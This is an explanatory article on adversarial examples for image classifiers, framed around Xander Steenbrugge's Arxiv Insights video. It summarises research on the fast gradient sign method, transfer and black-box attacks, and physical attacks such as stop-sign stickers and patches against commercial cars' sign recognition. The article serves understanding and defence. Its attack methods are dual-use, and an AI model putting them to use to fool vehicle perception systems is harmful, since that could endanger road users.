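# Xander Steenbrugge's Arxiv Insights video on adversarial examples

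## What is the video, and how was it received?

Arxiv Insights is a YouTube channel on which Xander Steenbrugge, a Belgian machine-learning engineer, explains research papers. One of its videos is about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered or built to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. The video covers small changes to images that fool a neural network, attacks that carry over from one network to another or work on physical objects, and proposed defences. It is for viewers with some technical background, whether or not they have read the papers. No transcript was available to check the video's wording, and the best dated record of how Steenbrugge framed the subject is an interview from April 2018.

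An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and gives a score or probability to each of a fixed set of labels, "pig" and "airliner" among them. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. An attacker who wants to fool one can use the gradient, the list of numbers giving how much the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training relies on the same calculus, applied to the weights. Patterson, in *Adversarial Examples*, a set of slides from the University of Toronto, puts the two operations side by side. Write J for the error and η for a small step size. Training replaces the weights w with w − η∇<sub>w</sub>J, which lowers the error. An attack leaves the weights alone and replaces the pixels x with x + η∇<sub>x</sub>J, which raises it. (With a minus sign, and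 the error measured against a wrong label of the attacker's choosing, the same step pushes the picture towards that label.)

The altered picture is an adversarial example. Haim (2021) showed students at the Weizmann Institute in Israel one such case in *Introduction To Adversarial Examples*. A network gives a photograph a 98.6% probability of being a pig. When a pattern, multiplied by 0.02 to keep it faint, is added to the photograph, the same network gives it a 99.0% probability of being an airliner.

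Writers define adversarial examples differently. Haim traces the term to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who used it for test images altered in a way that people cannot perceive. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives a looser definition, under which the data only have to look ordinary to a person. acolyer (2017), in the blog post *When DNNs go wrong*, uses the loosest of the three, which covers any input that someone constructed on purpose and that the network gets wrong. That post starts from work by Nguyen and colleagues on pictures that look like static or abstract patterns to a person but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Those pictures are not imperceptibly altered images, so they do not fit the 2013 definition. The loosest definition is the useful one for Steenbrugge's treatment, because he was also concerned with stickers on road signs, which anyone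 can see.

### Steenbrugge and the channel

Steenbrugge studied engineering at Ghent University and discovered machine learning through his thesis on brain-computer interfaces, as he recalled in onepointfour's *Ghost in the Machine Learning* (2022). He trained models on EEG data, the electrical signals that electrodes pick up from the brain, to work out which movement a person was imagining. Patients who are fully conscious but unable to move could use such a system to communicate, since the part of the brain that plans movement still works even though its signals don't reach the muscles. Riseupp, a site that lists online courses, gives his degrees as electrical engineering and business economics. It also calls him a civil engineer, probably a literal translation of the Belgian title for a university-trained engineer in any branch.

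By 2018 he was head of applied machine-learning research at ML6, a Belgian AI company. Analytics Vidhya's *Xander Steenbrugge*, a speaker biography from that year, says he had spent four years as a machine-learning consultant. His projects had included object tracking, reading text from images, image classification and chatbots. He had also begun a PhD in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, and aimed to apply it to industrial processes. KIKK's *Xander Steenbrugge* (2020) says his job at ML6 was to bring the latest research into the company's ongoing projects.

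Steenbrugge read new papers for a living and built image classifiers for clients. Neither biography lists any research of his own on adversarial examples, so the video is best taken as a practitioner's account of other people's results. That is a reasonable position from which to explain a field, but the original papers are the authority on any technical point.

The channel is named after arXiv, the online archive where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. In his description of the channel, Steenbrugge said that he read many machine learning papers, that papers can be dry and slow to get through, and that he tried to summarise what he took from them. He wanted to keep a technical point of view while making the material accessible to a bigger audience. These aims conflict a little. Anyone can follow a pair of pictures in which a pig is mistaken for an airliner,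 but the explanation involves gradients and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and an explainer has to decide how much of that to keep.

Steenbrugge's own work later moved away from adversarial examples. In 2019 he was still at ML6, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Xander Steenbrugge* page for a new event. He was preparing a free reinforcement learning course for edX and had a side project on generative adversarial networks. These differ from adversarial examples in that two networks train against each other, one producing images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. By 2020 he was an independent researcher and digital artist. He later used AI image generators to make a music video for the electronic producer Max Cooper, and by May 2024 he had co-founded a company called Eden Art.

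### The April 2018 interview

JAXenter, a news site for software developers, interviewed Steenbrugge before a machine-learning conference in Berlin where he was due to give a keynote, a session and a workshop. The organisers, ML Conference, published the interview on 20 April 2018 as *Cracking open the black box of Neural Networks*. Most of it is about why people find neural networks so hard to understand, and adversarial attacks are discussed as one part of that problem.

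When he was asked for a concrete example of a neural network, he gave a general definition, describing it as a chain of trainable numerical transformations that turns input data into output data. He said engineers could use that one scheme to build image classifiers, speech-to-text engines and programs that beat the best people at chess or Go.

He then described the "black box" problem. A trained network has millions of parameters, mainly weights, that interact in complicated ways, and nobody can tell what the network is doing by looking at them. This makes such models awkward to use where safety and predictable behaviour matter. He asked viewers whether they would rather have a diagnosis and a proposed treatment from a model that is 90% accurate and that we understand, or from one that is 99% accurate and that we don't.

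Steenbrugge did not connect that choice to adversarial attacks, but the attacks complicate it. An accuracy of 99% is normally measured on ordinary test data, so it does not guarantee that the model will handle inputs designed to cause errors. If people can follow how a model works, an engineer might at least inspect its rule and look for inputs that would make it fail.

The interviewer next asked how significant adversarial attacks are and how the issue would develop. Steenbrugge made four claims in a short answer.

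Steenbrugge began by calling the attacks a severe security risk for existing applications, and said the biggest problem was that humans cannot detect most of them. If so, having a person check the inputs would offer little protection, because most doctored pictures would look clean to them. He gave no figure for "most", and the share depends on what counts as an attack. Under Szegedy and colleagues' original definition, every adversarial example is imperceptible, so the claim is true by definition.

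Steenbrugge's example was a self-driving car that fails to recognise a stop sign because someone has put an adversarial sticker on it. He presented this as a hypothetical and cited no experiment, although researchers had by then tested altered stop signs. Unlike a faint change to pixels, the sticker is visible to passers-by, and only its effect on the car's software is hidden. The attack is also harder to carry out than the one in the pig picture, because the sticker has to work through a camera on a moving vehicle, at distances and in light that the attacker does not control.

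Steenbrugge's most far-reaching claim was that adversarial examples had exposed a weakness in the current generation of neural networks that biological brains don't have. This could mean only that people looking at the doctored pig still see a pig. It could also mean that no comparable trick works on human vision at all, but to establish that, someone would have to design images to fool people as carefully as attackers design them to fool networks. The phrase "current generation" also allows for later networks without the weakness.

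Many research groups were working on fixes for adversarial examples, and Steenbrugge thought this work would very likely lead to exciting discoveries and potential breakthroughs in AI. He did not say that the fixes would succeed. His prediction could hold even if they failed, because research on a failed defence can still teach people something about how networks process images.

The last question was why black boxes are hard to interpret and what researchers were doing about it. He repeated that there are too many moving parts for a person to follow. The first successful techniques, he said, generated pictures of what individual neurons respond to. More recent work tried to train an interface that translates a network's decision process into something people can read. Some of these interfaces used attention, showing which parts of the input the network weighted most heavily, and others used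 ordinary language.

The neuron pictures are more closely related to adversarial examples than is clear from the interview. A common way to make a neuron picture is to start from random noise, calculate how much the chosen neuron's activity would change if each pixel changed slightly, move every pixel in the direction that raises the activity, and repeat. An attacker uses the same procedure, changing the picture while the network stays fixed, but wants a wrong label on a picture that still looks right, whereas the researcher wants to learn what the neuron detects. A viewer who understands how neuron pictures are made already knows most of what is needed to understand an attack.

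### Reception

Published commentary on Steenbrugge's teaching covers the channel as a whole. Around 2020 it had about 45,000 subscribers, a large following for a technical channel with only 11 videos. An undated Riseupp page about him as an instructor later put the figure at over 75,000. He was still known for the channel after he left ML6. When he appeared on a podcast in May 2024, Analytics Vidhya's *In Conversation with Xander Steenbrugge* (2024) introduced him first as the YouTuber behind Arxiv Insights and then as a founder of Eden Art.

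Arxiv Insights also appeared in Rei Morikawa's list of 22 machine learning and technology channels for readers of any experience level, alongside much larger operations such as Crash Course and Google Cloud Platform. Morikawa's entry closely follows Steenbrugge's own description of the channel's purpose, so it suggests that the channel had become known but is weaker evidence that anyone had assessed its explanations.

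Praise for the channel is not evidence about the video on adversarial examples, which Morikawa does not mention. Subscribers may have come for reinforcement learning or generative adversarial networks and never watched it, and a subscriber count does not measure how many people finished or understood a particular video. Popularity is also not evidence that the science in the video was right, because most of the intended audience for a channel like this have not read the papers and could not catch a mistake.

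## How can a change too small to see fool an image classifier?

A good image classifier tolerates small random blemishes, and researchers had generally expected it to tolerate any change too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested that expectation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network label x + r as l, while keeping every pixel value in the legal range from 0 to 1. Finding the exact minimum is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser.

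The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network studied. It made AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, label a varied set of pictures all as "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The direction of the change evidently mattered much more than its size. One small network for reading handwritten digits got every image wrong after tailored changes averaging 0.058, but only 5% wrong after random noise of 0.3, which was about five times as strong.

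Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny "pockets" among all possible images. The pockets would be so rare that an ordinary test almost never includes one, yet so finely scattered that one lies close to nearly every picture. This would make a network's output highly irregular.

### The fast gradient sign method

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the reverse, that networks are fooled because they behave too much like simple linear formulas. The argument gave them an attack that needs one calculation in place of a long search. They named it the fast gradient sign method:

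x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(θ, x, y))

- x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered one.
- y is the correct label.
- θ stands for the network's weights.
- J is the network's error on that image and label.
- ∇<sub>x</sub> J is the gradient, with one number for each pixel value.
- sign turns each of those numbers into +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative.
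- ε (epsilon) is the largest amount by which any pixel value may change.

Suppose the gradient for three pixel values is 0.3, −0.02 and 0.001, and ε is 0.007. The method adds 0.007 to the first and third values and subtracts 0.007 from the second. The plain gradient step in Patterson's slides would move the first value 300 times as far as the third. This method moves all three by the same amount because the limit applies to each value separately, and moving any of them by less than ε would raise the error less. If the error changes linearly, it rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is 0.007 × 0.321, or about 0.0022, and this is the largest increase possible within the limit.

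The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, another image classifier. GoogLeNet gives the original a 57.7% probability of being a panda. After one step of the method with ε = 0.007, the picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet gives it a 99.3% probability of being a gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the method on whole test sets, which give better evidence of how often it works than one panda does. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On small colour photographs, with ε = 0.1 on a different pixel scale, the error rate was 87.15%. The changes to the digits are easy to see, since they span a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits without difficulty.

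### Why many tiny changes add up

The linear argument starts with a very simple classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, each change increases the score slightly. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

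A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each value changes by ε = 0.007, each change shifts the score by only about 0.00007. When all the changes push the score in the same direction, the total shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If their signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The aligned change is about 388 (√150,528) times as strong, even though each value changes by the same amount in both cases. These figures illustrate the argument and were not measured on a real network.

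A shift of 10.5 is very large for many classifiers. If a logistic function converts the score into a probability, raising the score from −5 to 5.5 raises the probability from 0.7% to 99.6%, whereas the random shift leaves it at about 0.7%.

The effect depends heavily on the number of pixels. A 28 × 28 greyscale digit has 784 values, so with the same average weight and ε, its score would shift by about 0.05. But if the weights shrank in proportion as images grew, the total shift would not grow.

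Although deep networks are nonlinear, engineers build them largely from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. To test how linearly a network behaves, Goodfellow and colleagues took a picture of a 4 and steadily increased ε. The scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This suggests that an attacker who moves in the right direction reaches a broad region of wrong answers rather than a tiny pocket. The arithmetic also fits the finding that training a network on randomly speckled digits barely helped, leaving an error rate of 86.2% on the attack.

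*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more strictly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images, and change slope only at the borders. If the linear account were exactly true, an image and its fast gradient sign version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the network's slope changes more often in the attack's direction than in random directions. It concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption, which is right if the assumption is exact linearity. But small effects can still add up across several regions if the slopes are similar, so the linear account may be approximately correct.

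Even if the arithmetic is right, it doesn't explain where the weights came from. Something in training must have made the network respond to patterns that people do not notice.

### Why networks respond to patterns people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the patterns are real evidence. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will pick up useful features that are not robust, including faint ones that mean nothing to a person.

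To test this, the researchers slightly altered a training photograph, say of a dog, so that an existing network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although anyone would still see a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network learned something useful from the perturbations, which suggests they weren't meaningless noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random. Guessing would get 10%, and normal training gets 95.3%.

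In that version, the alteration might add a little visible evidence for the new label. A stricter version avoids this problem by always replacing a given class with the same wrong one. If every dog were altered and labeled a cat, for instance, a network relying on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and fail on the ordinary test. Accuracy was still 43.7%. This lower figure is more persuasive because the visible content pointed toward the wrong answer.

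Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to have found the only cause. They acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. It treats adversarial examples as a mixture, some using real patterns in the data and some not.

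*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection by comparing how useful the features are to networks trained in several ways. A pattern that is useful only to networks trained in one way is harder to call a property of the images themselves.

A more recent line of work looks at how networks store features. Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity. Two directions can be at right angles on a sheet of paper, but a third cannot be at right angles to both, so measuring one feature picks up a little of the others. If a<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature i and v<sub>i</sub> its direction (with length 1), the reading for feature j is

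a<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> a<sub>i</sub>(v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>).

The sum is interference, and it would be zero if all the directions were at right angles. It stays small in an ordinary image because few features are active. An attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their interference adds up in the same direction. This is the same as the linear argument, but with features in place of pixels.

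Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to represent 100 features with 20 neurons. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Training the toy networks on adversarial examples had the opposite effect and reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how accurately a second network could rebuild ResNet18's internal activity from a few features. The second network did better on versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attack, which suggests those versions had less superposition.

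Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause. They acknowledge that their evidence from real networks is too weak to settle this, because nobody can yet change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, got a cleaner result from small artificial tasks. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks closely followed the direction the researchers had calculated from the overlaps.

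Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a modern type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and measured whether overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes had to share two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten. Both figures come from successful attacks, so the network with ten dimensions was still vulnerable, even though overlap in its final layer explained little about how the attacks worked. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

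These explanations are partly compatible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small effects can add up, and this can happen whether the network's sensitivity comes from faint patterns in photographs or from the crowded way it stores features. The explanations differ more sharply on what a perturbation contains. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it contains real evidence for the wrong class, which is why a new network can learn from it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it triggers a mix of useful features that happen to interfere with one another, and that the new network learns from those. The relabelling experiment alone does not show which account is right.

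### Do people have the same weakness?

In the ML Conference interview, Steenbrugge said that the weakness "is not present in our biological brains". Optical illusions are not a clear counterexample because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, people design them by hand, whereas an algorithm generates adversarial examples.

Two months before the interview appeared, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, posted *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, which tested how people respond to images altered by an algorithm. They could not calculate a gradient for a brain, so they built images to fool ten networks at once and hoped the effect would carry over to people. They put a blurring layer in front of each network to imitate the eye. Then they showed the images to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds,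 followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog.

The perturbations had ε = 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is large enough to see and more than 30 times the size of the one added to the panda image. Any perturbation that large might cause mistakes when people see an image only briefly, so the researchers also tested images with the same perturbation turned upside down. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. Of the 35 people sorting cats from dogs, 22 were less accurate with the adversarial version than with the flipped one.

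In another condition, both possible answers were wrong. For example, people saw an aeroplane, altered with ε = 40 so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and had to choose cat or dog. They chose the networks' answer significantly more than half the time, which loss of image quality alone would not explain.

People generally named the right object when they had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that this might be because feedback connections in the brain make people more robust, or because these networks can't be used to find the attacks that people remain vulnerable to.

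*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, described it in a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. In its most informative experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture side by side. Both might show an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some trials people chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck. A preference for the sharper or less damaged copy would not produce the right answer to both questions.

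With ε = 2, people chose the copy that matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The bias was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with ε. A network that wasn't used to make the images chose the matching copy on 85.3% of trials. People would score 52% if the perturbation determined their choice on 4 trials in 100 and they guessed on the rest. The equivalent for the network is about 71 trials in 100.

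Even that comparison understates the difference from the panda example. People in this experiment were asked which omelette was more catlike, a question they could answer without believing that either was a cat. In a separate test, they made few mistakes when naming single altered images, even at ε = 16. GoogLeNet replaced the panda's correct label with a wrong one and gave it 99.3% confidence. So Steenbrugge was wrong if he meant that human vision is not sensitive to these perturbations at all, but the experiments support him if he meant that people don't make the same confident errors.

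Other studies measured whether people can guess a network's wrong label, which is different from being fooled themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone found that 87% of participants did better than chance on images with a small altered patch. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. They attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Their criticism applies less to the omelette experiment, where participants answer by comparing two copies that show the same object.

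All of these attacks were designed on artificial networks, so they may underestimate what an attack designed on a brain could do. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* describes a method for attacking primate brain activity directly. Individual visual neurons were about as susceptible as artificial networks trained to resist attack. That undermines the idea that brain cells are immune, but a change in a neuron's activity is not the same as a mistaken label. The ordinary networks Steenbrugge was talking about are also much easier to fool than the specially trained ones used in this comparison.

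## Do the attacks work on other networks and on real objects?

The fast gradient sign method needs the network's gradient, which an attacker who has the network's weights can calculate directly. An attack like this, made with full knowledge of the model, is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the model's internals and can at most submit images and read the labels that come back. Anyone trying to fool a company's online service, or the camera system in someone else's car, would normally have to use a black-box attack.

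Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that an image altered to fool one network often fools another. An attacker who cannot see a target's weights can therefore train a substitute model, use its gradient to alter images, and try those images on the target. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that perturbations contain faint but useful patterns, this transfer is not surprising, because two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn some of the same patterns.

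### Attacks through a substitute model

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers automatically and gave customers only the predicted labels. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and the service produced a network that was 94.97% accurate. To attack it as an outsider would, they had the network label 150 other digits and trained a substitute on those labels. They generated new images from the old ones, had the network label those too, and retrained the substitute several times.

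The substitute was only 81.20% accurate, but that was enough because it just had to respond to perturbations in roughly the same way as the target. The researchers used it to alter 10,000 digits by the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and MetaMind's network got 84.24% of them wrong. They also trained a weaker substitute, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was 67.00% accurate, and its images still fooled the target 78.72% of the time.

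Papernot and colleagues also attacked models that Amazon and Google had trained for them, each about 92% accurate on ordinary digits. After 800 requests for labels, they made Amazon's model misclassify 96.19% of altered digits and Google's misclassify 88.94%. The substitute in both cases was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples carry over between models trained by different techniques.

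These success rates are for an easy case. Handwritten digits are simple images, and a change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white. The researchers also supplied the training data for all three models, although the simulated attacker did not use it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in this experiment was meant to learn from a customer's own data, whereas Google trained its Cloud Vision service on a large dataset of its own. On a traffic-sign network that Papernot and colleagues trained, 64.24% to 69.03% of the altered images transferred at the same ε.

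Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of the substitute's design as limited, but in one test of nine designs, the share of images that transferred ranged from 43% to 76%. The gap narrowed with larger perturbations.

### From image files to printed photographs

In all these attacks, the researchers sent a file straight to the model and so controlled every pixel. With a real object, a camera takes the picture and the attacker controls only the object. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists what can go wrong. The camera's distance and angle change as a car approaches a sign. Light and weather vary, and the lens may be dirty. The attacker cannot alter the background. A printer cannot reproduce every colour exactly, and a camera may not pick up a very faint pattern.

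Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how often ordinary digital attacks still work after the images are printed and photographed. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and printed them on an office printer. Then they photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photos to the network. They calculated the perturbations without accounting for the printer or the camera. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives the share that the network classified correctly when ε was 16 on the 0–255 scale.

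| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The crudest attack kept almost all of its effect when the images were printed and photographed, while the attack that had been nearly perfect on image files lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step methods rely on finer patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. Fainter perturbations also worked less well. With ε = 2, the one-step attack left the network 54.5% accurate on photos, compared with 65.7% on photos of unaltered prints.

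Selecting pictures in advance helped only the one-step attack. When the researchers kept only pictures on which the digital attack had already succeeded with high confidence, accuracy on photos from the one-step attack at ε = 16 fell to 5.1%. For the two attacks with many steps, it rose to 60.0% and 87.5%, perhaps because their high-confidence successes depended on fine adjustments that the camera lost. The conditions in all these tests were easy, with normal indoor light and a camera pointing almost straight at the page. Kurakin and colleagues also showed that several prints fooled a phone app running a different model, which was a physical black-box attack, but they gave no success rate for it.

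### Designing for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with changing viewpoints by including them in the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for the altered image x′ that maximises

E<sub>t∼T</sub>[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))].

- x is the original image.
- t is one simulated view, which might rotate, shrink or darken the image, and T is the range of views from which the computer draws at random.
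- P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the network gives to the attacker's chosen label y* for that view.
- d measures how different the altered and original images look in that view, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts.
- E is the average over views.

Using the logarithm gives a higher score to an attack that works fairly well from every angle than to one that works very well from only one. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from the left and right, while another gives it 0.6 from all three. The average logarithm is about −3.07 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so the method selects the second.

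For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface, and each t is a computer rendering of the object from a random position. Athalye and colleagues also simulated changes in lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make Inception v3 classify it as a rifle. In 100 photos from varied viewpoints, the network classified the turtle as a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and gave a correct turtle label twice. It classified a baseball with a pattern designed to produce the label "espresso" as an espresso in 59 photos out of 100, and as a baseball in 10. The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

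The turtle shows that changing the viewpoint does not reliably protect a classifier. However, the attack was still white-box, and fooling a classifier from a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

### Stickers and patches

Eykholt and colleagues similarly averaged over views, but they included photographs of real signs under different conditions because simulations can miss physical effects. They also restricted the changes to small areas of the sign and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. They ended up with a set of black and white stickers for a real stop sign.

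They built two classifiers to test the stickers, one trained on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. The American classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone and checking every tenth frame. The classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of those frames. The German classifier, tested with a similar set of stickers designed for it, chose a different speed limit in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames.

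The American classifier was much less confident than GoogLeNet had been about the gibbon. In the stationary tests, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of between 37% and 79%, and from some angles "Stop" was almost as probable. The researchers had also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With less careful cropping, the American classifier gave the chosen wrong label for about 70% of images and a wrong label of any kind for 90%. For the German classifier, the figures were about 60% and 100%. A wrong label could be dangerous even if it is not the one the attacker wanted.

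An attacker who doesn't try to be subtle doesn't need to alter the object. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues designed a round, brightly patterned sticker that makes a classifier report a toaster. They designed it to work on average across many background pictures, positions, sizes and rotations, so it could also work in new scenes. The network VGG16 gave a photo of a banana on a table a 97% probability of being a banana. With the printed patch beside the banana, the network gave "toaster" 99%.

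Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier has to choose one label even when a picture contains several things, and the patch is stronger evidence for a toaster than the banana is for a banana. The patch was also more effective than a same-sized photo of a real toaster. To test transfer, they designed a patch on four networks and tried it on a fifth. This black-box attack was reliable only with a fairly large patch. The printed patch had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

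### Can people detect the attacks?

Steenbrugge told ML Conference that most attacks are "undetectable by humans", which fits faint digital perturbations better than it fits the stickers or the toaster patch. Eykholt and colleagues call their perturbation "visible, but inconspicuous", and they shaped it like graffiti because drivers are used to seeing graffiti on signs.

But a visible attack can still go unnoticed. Brown and colleagues note that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that a person who saw the patch might take it for art. Steenbrugge's "under the radar" worry therefore still applies in a weaker form, since people can see the object without realising that it is an attack.

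Some physical attacks are also much harder to see. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated Kurakin and colleagues' procedure with six printed images and limits on ε from 2 to 16, but used the network's responses to photographs of the prints to calculate the perturbation. In many cases accuracy on the photographs fell to zero. However, six pictures on flat paper are very different from a road sign in the rain. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering the object, so the attacker needs access to the camera.

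### Tests on production cars

The stop-sign stickers closely match Steenbrugge's example of a self-driving car, but the only car involved was used to carry the phone. The researchers wrote in 2017 that the attack would probably not work unchanged on then existing self-driving cars, according to Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017).

One reason to doubt the sticker result was that the classifiers received a picture already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene before labeling it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that the original stickers did not fool detectors. The sticker researchers responded with a new design aimed at detectors. Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* describes a video test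 in which YOLO, a widely used detector, missed the altered stop sign in almost every frame. The new stickers could also fool Faster R-CNN, another standard detector.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. The researchers altered speed-limit signs without access to the car's software, and the signs consistently fooled the system in real driving. This success on one system doesn't show how common the weakness is.

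*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested existing attacks on the sign-recognition systems in top-selling car brands. Some attacks worked very reliably against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not work across commercial systems in general, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. The 84.8% from the 2017 drive-by test is therefore a poor guide to the danger on real roads.

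A likely reason is that many commercial systems store where they have detected a sign. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work almost continuously as the car approaches. Suppose a sticker hides the sign in 85% of frames and the system checks ten. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden in all ten only about 20% of the time (0.85<sup>10</sup>). For a fake sign, one detection may be enough. A pattern that passes for a sign in just 20% of frames would succeed at least once in ten frames about 89% of the time. Real frames are not independent, since neighbouring ones look alike, but memory still makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier.

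UC Irvine (2025) announced the study in more alarming terms, saying that cheap stickers could stop some vehicles from detecting signs and make others detect signs that weren't there. The lead researcher, Ningfei Wang, said the memory effect made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The announcement reasonably describes what an attacker might achieve, but it gives little sense of how often the attacks failed.

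Some newer work still relies on small-scale tests. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches along the edges of traffic signs that kept working at various distances and angles. The researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, which is much smaller than a real sign, and tested them on research models.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) had far more success with real cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an AI image generator to make patterns that look to people like logos or graffiti but that sign-recognition systems detect as particular signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt without touching a real sign. Ma and colleagues argue that earlier attacks, which adjusted individual pixels, worked poorly on other models because they were fitted too closely to the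 model used to design them.

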